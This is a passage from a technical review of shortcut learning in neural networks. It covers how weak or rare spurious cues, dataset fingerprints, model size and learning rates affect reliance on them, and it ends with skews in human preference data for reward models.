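Qiu and colleagues also found that different neurons learned the two features. In runs with 90% agreement, the neurons that had learned the cue continued to encode it, while others gradually learned the core feature. To look for the same division in image networks, they retrained the final layer once to predict the cue and once to predict the object. Very few neurons had large weights in both versions. LaBonte and Muthukumar found a similar split in simulations. This division helps explain why retraining only the final layer can repair a shortcut, since retraining can reduce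 the weights on the cue neurons without disturbing the others.

Whether the cue neurons last depends on the strength of the correlation. At high agreement rates, their weights stayed large through long training, even when Qiu and colleagues penalised large weights. At about 60% agreement, the weights shrank and the cue became harder to recover as the network learned the core feature. The evidence that networks retain a cue after learning the core feature is therefore much better for strong cues than for weak ones.

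Some reliance should remain even at low agreement rates, because finite training never makes the network completely certain. Qiu and colleagues describe the output as the sum of a core part, which always favours the right label, and a cue part, which favours the label that the cue indicates. For a given level of confidence from the core part, one can calculate the size of the cue part that makes the average loss smallest:

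| Agreement rate | Core part gives 50% | Core part gives 90% | Core part gives 99% | Limit as the core part approaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.47 |

The cue part starts at the full log-odds and falls to half of that, the same limit as in the four-point task. The core part keeps growing, so the cue's share of the output goes to zero. Qiu and colleagues write that the cue part itself goes to zero in the limit, but their loss formula gives half the log-odds.

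These values are lower than in the first bird example, where the full 0.20 was right at every level of doubt. In that example, a 90% probability meant that the bird's appearance was misleading in one case out of ten. Here the core feature is always right, and the network is at 90% only because its training isn't finished.

If the network weights a cue at half its log-odds, a misleading 55% cue can reverse the network's answer only on images where the core part gives the right label a probability below 52.5%. A misleading 95% cue can do so whenever that probability is below about 81%.

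## How many weak features add up

Arithmetic supports Bissoto and colleagues' warning that many weak biases might combine. A hundred independent cues that each match the label 55% of the time can together identify it 84% of the time. Networks also recover signals from real images and text that people can hardly detect. There is much less evidence on whether a model trained for another task relies on such signals.

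### A vote among 100 cues

Suppose that bird photographs contain 100 two-valued cues, such as a slight tint or a grainy background, and that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common. Each cue suggests the right label in 55% of the photographs. Among photographs with the same label, the cues are independent. A simple classifier picks the label that most cues suggest, or picks at random if they tie.

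On average, 55 of the 100 cues are right. The number varies between photographs with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. The majority is wrong only when the count is about one standard deviation or more below average, which happens about 16% of the time.

| Number of independent cues | Accuracy if each is right 52% of the time | Accuracy if each is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
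| 1 | 52% | 55% |
| 25 | 58% | 69% |
| 100 | 66% | 84% |
| 400 | 79% | 98% |

One cue can lower the average loss by only 0.005 nats, but all 100 together can lower it by about 0.34, which is half the loss of a classifier that assigns equal probability to both classes. Testing the cues one at a time would miss this combined effect, and the bias prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 would still be zero.

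Together, the cues can also overrule much stronger evidence than one cue can alone. Each cue shifts the log-odds by 0.20, so a typical split of 55 cues to 45 shifts them by 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. If that split favours the wrong label, the cues outweigh the bird's appearance whenever the appearance supports the right label with a probability below 88%. A single misleading cue outweighs the appearance only when that probability is below 55%.

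The damage from distribution shift depends on how many cues change at once. If ten of the 100 cues reversed, so that each was right only 45% of the time, the vote would still be right for 79% of photographs. If all 100 reversed, it would be right for 16%.

### When the cues are correlated

Independence is a strong assumption. An overcast sky, for example, can affect both the tint and the contrast of a photograph. Cues that share an influence tend to be wrong in the same photographs, so each extra cue adds less than an independent one would.

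If every pair of cues has correlation ρ among photographs with the same label, 100 cues provide about as much information as 100/(1 + 99ρ) independent ones. The table gives approximate accuracies when the correlation comes from one influence that all the cues share.

| Correlation between cues | How often two cues suggest the same label | Equivalent number of independent cues | Accuracy of the vote |
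|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% | 100 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 51.0% | 50 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 53.0% | 17 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 55.5% | 9 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 75.3% | 2 | 56% |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 55% |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in any one pair of cues, removes more than half of the gain from voting. Adding more cues doesn't help much, because at that correlation a million of them are only as informative as 20 independent ones and give 67% accuracy. The 84% figure is therefore optimistic for features of real photographs, which often have common causes.

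On the other hand, a majority vote is a crude way to combine cues. A network can give better cues more weight, discount near-duplicates and use combinations of cues. Testing features one at a time would not have found the XOR rule, for example.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, breast density alone predicted a patient's race with an AUC of 0.54, and density and age together reached 0.61. A network that used the mammograms reached 0.81. Density and age therefore explain little of the network's performance. The rest could come from many weak cues or from one strong cue that nobody has identified.

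### Naming the dataset an image comes from

In 2011, Torralba and Efros introduced "Name That Dataset", a game in which a classifier identifies which dataset an image comes from. Liu and He repeated it in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) with three large datasets that researchers use to train general vision models. YFCC has 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned images from the internet, and DataComp has a billion images from a broad crawl of the web.

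A network trained on a million images from each of three image collections was tested on 10,000 other images from each. It identified the right collection for 84.7% of them, where guessing would give 33.3%. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers who tried the same task, with unlimited time to browse labelled examples, averaged 45.4%, and only two exceeded 50%.

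Liu and He then tried all 20 combinations of three collections from a pool of six, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them. The other four all include both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same web crawl. The networks did worst where the sources were most alike, as one would expect if they detect traces of how people collected the images.

Memorising the training images can't explain accuracy on new ones, and two further checks support this. Increasing the training images per collection from 10,000 to a million improved accuracy on new images from 72.4% to 84.7%. Liu and He also drew three sets at random from YFCC alone, so the sets had no real differences. Networks could memorise small versions of these sets, but scored only about 33% on new images.

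### Which clues the networks use

To find out what distinguishes the three collections, Zeng, Yin and Liu removed most of the information from the images and trained a new classifier on what was left (*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, 2024).

| Information left | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
| List of objects present | about 52% |
| All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
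| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Outlines from an edge detector | 71.0% |
| Estimated depth at each point | 73.1% |
| Full image | 82.0% |

A network given only the average colour of each image, which is three numbers, did slightly better than the researchers who saw whole images. The collections evidently differ in many ways, some weak and others fairly strong. But these clues overlap, because outlines and captions both identify objects, so the results don't show how much a network gains by combining independent clues.

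In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) attribute much of the accuracy to image size. Images in the three collections have different original sizes, and resizing them all to 224×224 pixels leaves faint traces. Their networks assigned 75 to 83% of meaningless 100×100-pixel textures to DataComp and 49 to 57% of 640×640-pixel textures to CC, the collections where those sizes are common. Shrinking the photographs to 112×112 pixels before enlarging them to 224×224, which weakens the traces, reduced accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

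In another test, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences scored 88 to 89%, better than networks trained on the full images. The differences contain fine detail from the picture, such as the edges of objects, as well as resizing artefacts, though Saleknia and Sabokrou treat them as artefacts alone.

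Content must matter too, because written captions contain hardly any trace of resizing, yet a classifier using only captions reaches 63.8% accuracy. Liu and He's networks also reached 68.4% on images reduced to 32×32 pixels, where few resizing traces should survive.

Saleknia and Sabokrou nevertheless conclude that differences in content are small. They used features from a pretrained network, which mainly capture content, to sort the images into three clusters without the dataset labels. The clusters matched the datasets for only 47% of the images. A simple classifier trained on the same features with the labels reached 66.9% accuracy, although some of that accuracy may come from traces of resizing that remain in the features.

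Clustering is a poor test for weak signals. It groups images by their largest differences, such as whether they show people or landscapes, and can miss a signal spread thinly over many features. Training with labels finds such a signal because combining the features lowers the loss.

Text collections also have fingerprints. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, two collections filtered from the same web archive. It classified 87.4% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% on 100 passages each, about the same as a classifier that only counted words.

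No single property explained the model's accuracy. Removing line breaks, list markers and other formatting lowered it to 72.4%. When another language model rewrote the passages, accuracy fell to between 66.0% and 83.2%, depending on how much of the original wording and format that model was instructed to keep.

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer, had already raised the idea that networks use signals people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed these examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that people can't interpret and that small changes can disrupt. They described these features as highly predictive, so their work is not evidence about weak cues. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argued that some adversarial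 examples don't use such features.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling at Dartmouth trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, habits that a knee X-ray should not reveal. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

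The networks were ResNet-18s, the same fairly small type that Bissoto and colleagues used. According to Medical Independent (2025), their AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where chance is 0.50.

The likely explanation is that eating and drinking habits vary with where and when a clinic took the X-ray. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* mentions differences in equipment and markers that identify the clinic. The networks could also learn the year of the X-ray. Attempts to remove such clues had little success because a network that could no longer use one clue learned another it had not used before.

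This substitution is a problem for anyone who tests and removes features one at a time. It also suggests that several clues carry overlapping information about the patient's habits. But an AUC of 0.63 doesn't require many clues. Identifying the clinic could be enough if bean eating differed enough from place to place.

### Recovering a signal and relying on it

In both dataset classification and the knee study, the signal was the training target. The results show that networks can recover it when trained to do so, but not that a model trained for another task, such as diagnosing arthritis, relies on it.

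A model can use dataset identity as a shortcut only when it is trained on several datasets in which the labels have different frequencies, as with the pneumonia scans from several hospitals. Dataset identity can't help a model trained on a single dataset because it is the same for every example.

Generative models are a partial exception. Mansour and Heckel generated new passages with three language models, each trained on a different text collection. A classifier trained on the original collections identified the right collection for 89.2% of these passages, almost the same as its 89.8% on original text. The language models had not been trained to reveal their sources, but their task was to imitate the text, including the features that identify its source, so this result is not evidence of a shortcut in some other task.

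*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* tests more directly whether networks rely on such features, using 17,587 X-rays. Networks predicted the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. A network trained to detect fractures had an AUC of 0.78 on a random test set. Its AUC fell to 0.67 on a test set where fracture risk was balanced across patient traits, and to 0.52, indistinguishable from chance, when hospital variables were balanced as well.

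The fracture network therefore relied mainly on these variables, or on features correlated with them. The test covers all the variables together, and some may be strongly associated with fractures, so it doesn't show that weak cues caused the problem.

### Too much weight on weak features

The best classifier gives a weak feature only a small weight. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), Leino, Black and colleagues found that gradient descent tends to give weak features too much weight when training data are scarce. This can skew a classifier towards one label. If half the examples belong to a class and the classifier assigns 60% of all examples to it, the bias amplification is 10 percentage points. Hall and colleagues instead measured whether a network exaggerates the link between a feature and a label. Leino and colleagues didn't separate spurious from core features, but the mechanism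 could apply to either.

The artificial data have two equally common classes, two strong features, one indicating each class, and many weak features that are all higher on average in class 1. Each feature's average differs by 1 between the classes, but the noise has a variance of 1 in the strong features and, for example, 10 in the weak ones. With a variance of 10, a single weak feature would classify only 56% of examples correctly.

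The best classifier weights each feature by its difference in averages divided by its variance, so a weak feature should get a tenth of the weight of a strong one. But if gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, the first update depends only on the difference in averages. Weak and strong features therefore get equal weights at first, and later updates have to correct this. Leino and colleagues found that the excess weight was larger for noisier features and shrank as the training set grew.

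The skew arises because the weak features average 1 in class 1 and 0 in class 0. Giving them positive weights raises the scores of class 1, so the cut-off between the classes has to rise too, but the first update doesn't move it. After one such update with 1,000 weak features of variance 3, a classifier would get nearly all of class 1 right but only about half of class 0, so it would put about 75% of examples in class 1, a bias of 25 points. That is close to the 24.1 points Leino and colleagues measured after training on data of this kind.

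In this calculation, moving the cut-off to the midpoint between the classes would make nearly every prediction right, even with the excess weight on weak features. The skew therefore depends on the cut-off as well as the weights. It also depends on the training method, since some classifiers trained without stochastic gradient descent had much less skew on the same kind of data.

Leino and colleagues also measured the skew on nine real datasets, then removed the features with the least influence on the output. The table shows six of these datasets. They used deep networks for CelebA and CIFAR-10, removing features from the final layer, and logistic regression for the others.

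| Dataset | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 47.3 points | 10.0 points | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 47.4 points | 8.0 points | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Glioma | 17.4 points | 12.2 points | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| CelebA, attractiveness | 7.7 points | 0.2 points | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Arcene | 2.7 points | 1.2 points | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10, bird or frog | 1.8 points | 0.4 points | 93.0% | 94.0% |

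The size of the effect varies greatly between datasets. On the prostate data, the classifier misclassified 47.3% of examples, and nearly all the errors favoured the same class. Removing weak features made this almost useless classifier a good one. On the micromass dataset, the bias was only 0.7 points and removing features didn't help.

These results give stronger evidence that weak features can do harm than that the skew comes from having more of them for one class. The prostate and smokers data had the largest skews, although only 44% and 50% of their features pointed to the more common class. In the pc/mac dataset, 61% did, but the skew was only 1.6 points. Removing features from the prostate data until both classes had the same number made almost no difference.

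Overweighting may not be specific to gradient descent. *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2024) found something similar in random forests, which combine many decision trees without gradient descent. With less training data, the measured importance of strong and weak features became more equal.

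## Model size, ease of learning and training settings

Two features can predict the label equally well and still affect a network very differently. In the breast-scan experiments of Won and colleagues, every planted property matched the label perfectly, but networks relied heavily on the scanner's field strength and much less on ethnicity. Availability, meaning how easily a network picks up a feature, explains part of this difference. The effect of network size also varies. Larger networks can do worse than smaller ones when a correlation is strong and better when it is weak, and changing the learning rate can reverse which does better.

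### Availability and predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets in which they could set a feature's availability and predictivity separately. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature points to the right label, so with balanced classes it is the agreement rate.

Each example starts as two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. Both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. Hermann and colleagues multiply each number by a chosen factor and by a random 100-dimensional direction vector, then add the two resulting vectors to make the network's input. A feature with a larger factor makes up more of the input, which should make it more available.

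Their measure of bias compares the trained network with the best possible classifier. On a grid of 900 test points, they checked how closely the network's answers followed the shortcut feature rather than the core feature, then subtracted the same figure for the best classifier. A score of zero means that the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the best classifier does.

When both features had a predictivity of 90%, networks were biased towards the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they were biased towards it even when it was less predictive, for example when its predictivity was 85% and its availability factor was 64 times that of the core feature. The bias in that setting grew with the depth of the network. Linear models had little bias, but networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units were biased.

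The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape was one of the two features. A ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour predicted the label less well. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that networks learned rare patterns more readily when the patterns changed the image more.

Unlike in the earlier bird example, the two features in the synthetic data have noise with a correlation of 0.6, so they tend to be wrong together. When the core feature's predictivity is 90%, the best classifier gives the shortcut no weight if the shortcut's predictivity is 78%. Below 78%, the weight should be negative, because subtracting the shortcut cancels some of the noise in the core feature. The right weight for a weak cue therefore depends on both its predictivity and how its errors relate to those of the core feature.

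### How available a weak cue has to be

Hermann and colleagues also analysed the trade-off mathematically, using the neural tangent kernel. For every pair of examples, this kernel gives how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In very wide networks it stays almost constant during training, so researchers can use it to predict what the network will learn.

They found no preference for available features in a linear network. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which replace negative sums with zero), the feature with the larger product of two quantities has more influence. One quantity is the feature's availability factor, and the other is the distance of its class averages from zero, measured in units of noise. Predictivity determines that distance, so one can calculate how many times more available a cue must be to match the core feature:

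| Predictivity of the cue | Core feature at 90% | Core feature at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 26 times | 46 times |
| 55% | 10 times | 19 times |
| 60% | 5 times | 9 times |
| 80% | 1.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 85% | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |

The advantage needed is modest for an 80% cue and very large for a 52% cue. These estimates are rough because the analysis assumes little noise and replaces the exact kernel with a simpler formula. The analysis is also better evidence for the direction of the preference than for its size. Hermann and colleagues measured a feature's influence by how the output responds to rescaling that feature, and the two features differed only from the ninth derivative onwards.

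The table gives the point where the cue has as much influence as the core feature. A cue can have some influence well before that.

### Backgrounds and smiles

Hermann and colleagues then trained ResNet-18s on natural images from Waterbirds, with the background as the shortcut, and CelebA, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the shortcut. As the shortcut became more predictive of the label, accuracy rose on images where the two agreed and fell on images where they did not. Both changes were much larger than they would be for the best classifier, so Hermann and colleagues concluded that the shortcut was more available than the core feature.

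This comparison is demanding because it assumes a classifier that always recognises the bird. In the Waterbirds test, the bird had a predictivity of 99%. If bird and background are independent clues, such a classifier should follow the background over the bird only when the background is right more than 99% of the time. A real network has to recognise the bird from pixels and remains unsure about many images. Some of its extra reliance on the background therefore comes from the bird being hard to recognise, rather than from the background being especially easy.

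Their experiments on the images themselves are better evidence. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds. A feature's availability therefore affects how much the network relies on it, even when its correlation with the label stays the same.

### Does availability depend on the correlation?

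In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) tried to measure availability in existing datasets. The eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) are patterns of output that a network learns independently of one another, and each has an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. Lim and colleagues proved that in a linear network, patterns shared by large groups of examples have larger eigenvalues, so the network quickly learns a shortcut that most examples contain.

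Large groups also keep more influence after training, as long as examples within a group vary. Suppose two majority and two minority groups each have their own typical direction in the input, and the four directions are perpendicular and of length 1. If the noise has a variance of 0.1, the formula gives a majority direction about four times the weight of a minority direction at 95% agreement, but only 6% more at 55%. If the variance is 0.01, a majority direction gets 37% more weight at 95% agreement and 1% more at 55%. Evenly spread weak correlations therefore produce little imbalance in this model.

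The analysis uses squared error, which does not tend towards the max-margin classifier. Lim and colleagues also showed that a strong penalty on large outputs makes the usual classification loss behave like squared error. Max-margin classification, which Nagarajan and colleagues used to explain geometric skew, is therefore not the only source of shortcuts.

For real networks, Lim and colleagues measured how closely a set of labels matched the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and called this availability. On Waterbirds and CelebA, "shortcut labels" had slightly higher availability than the true labels (about 83% against 82% on Waterbirds). But the researchers chose the shortcut labels based on the answer the network gave most often in each group of test images, which guarantees that the network's answers match the shortcut labels at least as well as they match the true labels.

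They also found that a shortcut's availability rose when they strengthened its correlation with the label. By this measure, a weak correlation makes a cue less available as well as less predictive, so availability and predictiveness aren't independent, although they were in the synthetic data of Hermann and colleagues. A network may also use a shortcut that has a low availability score. When Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds and trained a network from scratch, the background had lower availability than the true label, but the network's answers ended up closer to the background. The network had first learned to classify every bird as a landbird, which hid the background's role.

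### Pretraining

Pretraining can make the core feature more available. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18s to tell dogs from cats on images in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A network trained from scratch relied mostly on colour. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, relied mostly on the kind of animal.

This is a single task with a strong correlation, and the pretraining data covered exactly the objects the task required. Pretraining did not prevent shortcuts in other studies. Lim and colleagues also used networks pretrained on ImageNet for Waterbirds and CelebA, and Yang and colleagues used one for photographs in unusual settings. Hermann and colleagues found that changes to the background still affected pretrained networks. The benefit probably depends on whether pretraining has taught the network the core feature it needs.

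### When larger models do worse

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that larger models rely more on shortcuts. An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. Sagawa and colleagues gave each example in a small group more weight in the loss, so that all four groups counted equally, and then varied the size of the model.

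For CelebA, they trained ResNet-10s of increasing width to recognise blond hair. For Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network, and varied the number of combinations from 1 to 10,000.

| Model | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA, wide networks that fit all training examples | 100% | below 40% |
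| Waterbirds, 90 combinations | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all training examples | 100% | at most 57.6% |

Average test accuracy improved with size, so an ordinary test would have favoured the larger models.

A small model can't fit every example separately, so if it relies on the background, it misclassifies many of the upweighted minority examples and its training loss is high. A large model can rely on the background and memorise the exceptions, for instance by using chance details of each image. Once a model can fit every training example, the extra weight on the minority makes no difference in the long run, because training approaches the same max-margin classifier with or without it.

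With ordinary training, which gives every example the same weight, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size. The larger models therefore lost the benefit of upweighting, but their size did not cause them to use the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies ordinary training and proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss. Some reliance can improve performance when the test data resemble the training data.

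### The same models with weaker correlations

Sagawa and colleagues tested when increasing model size does harm by training models on 3,000 artificial examples, each with 100 core and 100 spurious inputs. In their standard setting, the spurious attribute agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the core inputs were far noisier than the spurious ones. The best small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 45%.

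Increasing model size did less harm as the agreement rate fell. At 50%, large models did better than every small one. Increasing size also did no harm when the spurious inputs were noisier than the core inputs. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to learn whichever solution requires memorising fewer examples.

A rough count supports this explanation. Taken together, the 100 core inputs identify the label in about 84% of examples, so a model that uses only those has to memorise at least 16%. The spurious inputs identify their attribute almost perfectly, so a model that uses only those has to memorise the minority examples. That is 10% of the data at 90% agreement but 45% at 55% agreement, where the core inputs are much the cheaper choice. (A model can also combine the two, so this is only a comparison of extremes.)

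Sagawa and colleagues' theorem covers an even more extreme case, in which the majority groups contain at least 99.95% of the examples. A large enough model then gets at most a third of the worst group right. The theorem is no reason to expect larger models to exploit a 55% correlation more.

CelebA is not a clear counterexample, even though guessing hair colour from gender is right for only 55% of its training images. Its groups are very uneven. Blond men make up 0.9% of the images, so a large model can easily memorise them while using gender to help identify blond people. The size of this smallest group matters, but the overall agreement rate doesn't show it.

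Sagawa and colleagues also balanced the groups by discarding most of the data. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the CelebA images reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 74.4% for the small network trained on all the images with upweighting. Larger models did better on balanced data, both on average and in the worst group.

### Size and rare patterns

Yang and colleagues found that network size had no consistent effect on the learning of rare patterns, which they contrasted with the results of Sagawa and colleagues. On the simpler images, they compared fully connected networks, with one or two hidden layers of 256 or 512 units, and a convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, they compared ResNets with 20, 34 and 110 layers and VGG-16, which has a different design.

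The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in several ways. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, some training examples contradict the shortcut, and a larger network that uses the shortcut can memorise them. The patterns that Yang and colleagues planted had no exceptions, so a small network could use them without having to memorise any.

The two studies also covered different ranges of model size. Sagawa and colleagues included models too small to fit the training data, and the harm appeared as models became large enough to fit it. Yang and colleagues probably used no networks that small, since their smallest on MNIST had about 200,000 weights for 60,000 images. Yang and colleagues also measured how much the pattern changed the output, whereas Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst group. Neither study tested how size affects reliance on a cue that is both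 rare and sometimes wrong.

### Learning rates

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested different learning rates on many networks and datasets, usually training each network until it classified every training example correctly. Networks trained at higher rates generally relied less on spurious features, up to the point where training became unstable.

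One of their tasks was to recognise ten digits whose colours agreed with the label 97.5% of the time. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates they tried, measured on test images where colour gave no information.

| Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Convolutional, similar to VGG-11 | 88.2% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
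| ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 61.6% | 85.3% |

ResNet-50's worst result was 17 points below the fully connected network's worst, but its best result was 10 points above the fully connected network's best. Comparing model sizes at a single learning rate could therefore favor either network. The gains were smaller on natural images. For a transformer network trained on CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%.

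Other settings had similar effects. With ResNet-18 on the coloured digits, changing the batch size (the number of examples per step) moved accuracy between 68.4% and 90.3%, and changing the penalty on large weights moved it between 71.7% and 89.7%. Barsbey and colleagues favour high learning rates partly because these also produced networks that lost little accuracy when many of their units were removed. The effect of these settings also helps explain why Idrissi and colleagues did so well on Waterbirds just by tuning ordinary training.

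### Would a higher learning rate help with weak or rare cues?

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Early in training, a network often relies on the spurious feature, and a high learning rate makes its outputs grow quickly. The network then becomes very confident in its wrong predictions on minority examples, and those examples dominate the loss.

In a two-class task, suppose a network follows only the cue, which agrees with the label in 97.5% of examples. If its output gives the cue's label a log-odds of 2, the minority examples, where the cue is wrong, account for 30% of the total loss. At a log-odds of 6, they account for 98%. Consistent with this, test accuracy across the authors' training runs correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that minority examples reached.

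The same mechanism should matter much less for a weak correlation. At 55% agreement, minority examples already account for 93% of the loss at a log-odds of 2, and training would not make a network that uses only the cue even that confident. A rare cue without exceptions has no minority examples for the network to get wrong. A high learning rate might still help in either case, but for some other reason.

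Barsbey and colleagues argue that high learning rates improve ordinary image classification by protecting networks from "hidden/rare" spurious correlations. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they picked test images that networks trained at high rates usually got right and those trained at low rates usually got wrong. They then estimated which pixels most influenced the answers. Networks trained at low rates depended more on backgrounds, colours and textures, while those trained at high rates depended more on the outlines of objects. In measurements on whole datasets, including ImageNet, networks trained at high rates also used the background less.

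This is evidence that the learning rate affects which features of ordinary photographs networks use. But Barsbey and colleagues did not measure how often particular backgrounds appeared with particular labels, so the correlations could be weak, rare or quite strong. A network that recognises objects better for some other reason might also rely more on their outlines.

### What capacity leaves unexplained

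*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that reliance on spurious features varied more between classes than between models. This fits better with causes in the data, such as how clear a class's core feature is and how prominent its usual background is, than with model size as the main cause. If size were the main cause, large networks would be expected to rely on spurious features more (or less) than small ones across most classes.

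A network with enough capacity can memorise the exceptions in its training data, so it classifies them all correctly but still fails on new ones. Memorisation matters most when exceptions are few. A weak correlation that runs through the whole dataset has too many exceptions to memorise easily, and a rare cue may have none, so a smaller model is unlikely to protect reliably against either.

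## Small skews in human preference data and the reward models trained on them

Learning from a 54% correlation barely changes a classifier's answers, but a similar skew in human preferences can change a language model's answers much more, because the model is trained in two steps. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then optimise the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The second step can greatly amplify a small difference in reward. In theory, a 54.4% preference for technical jargon is enough to put jargon in most of a model's answers. Real reward models favour some surface features more than people do, but the evidence that small skews in their training data are the cause is mixed.

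### From pairs of answers to a reward

To train a reward model, developers collect prompts with two answers each and ask people which answer is better. The reward model gives each answer a score, its reward. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two rewards into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Training adjusts the model's weights to give people's actual choices a high probability. A's reward minus the other's is therefore the log-odds that people prefer A. If people prefer A 54.4% of the time, for example, the difference is about 0.18.

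A feature that both answers share cancels out, so the model can learn about jargon only from pairs in which one answer has more of it. If people choose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of otherwise equal pairs, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly has to give jargon a bonus of 0.18. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of that bonus more precise but wouldn't shrink the bonus. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* reaches a similar conclusion for preference training in general.

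### Jargon, lists and length

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, the training data for many leading open reward models. It looked at five features: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time; for structure, the figure was 65.5%.

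Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested four reward models trained on this collection, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The language model GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions keeps the general effects of rewriting out of the result. There were 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. (The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because those required expertise.)

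The reward models disagreed with the human majority on over half the jargon pairs and over half the vagueness pairs, but on only about 15% of the structure pairs. The disagreement rate averaged 39.4% over all five features.

Models can often disagree with people about a feature without favouring it. The models chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, the two would have disagreed in about 49% of pairs. So the models had no overall preference for jargon, but they didn't share people's dislike of it. The models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%.

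Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 when people chose and +0.36 when the reward models chose. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, which understates the contrast because the correlations have opposite signs. Both correlations come from the rewritten pairs, so neither describes the training data.

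The paper plots the correlations for the training sample without giving their values, and describes those for structure and jargon as positive. The percentages limit how large these correlations can be. If a feature is either present or absent and the answers are in random order, the correlation is at most 0.09 for jargon (2 × 0.544 − 1) and 0.31 for structure. It is lower if many pairs don't differ in the feature.

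### Did the training skew cause the preferences?

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may turn subtle skews in their training data into much stronger preferences. The models' choices fit this suggestion better than their disagreements with people do. The models chose structure far more often than jargon, as people had in the training sample. They disagreed with people less about structure, even though it had the larger skew, but disagreement is the wrong measure here because people also liked structure in the rewritten pairs.

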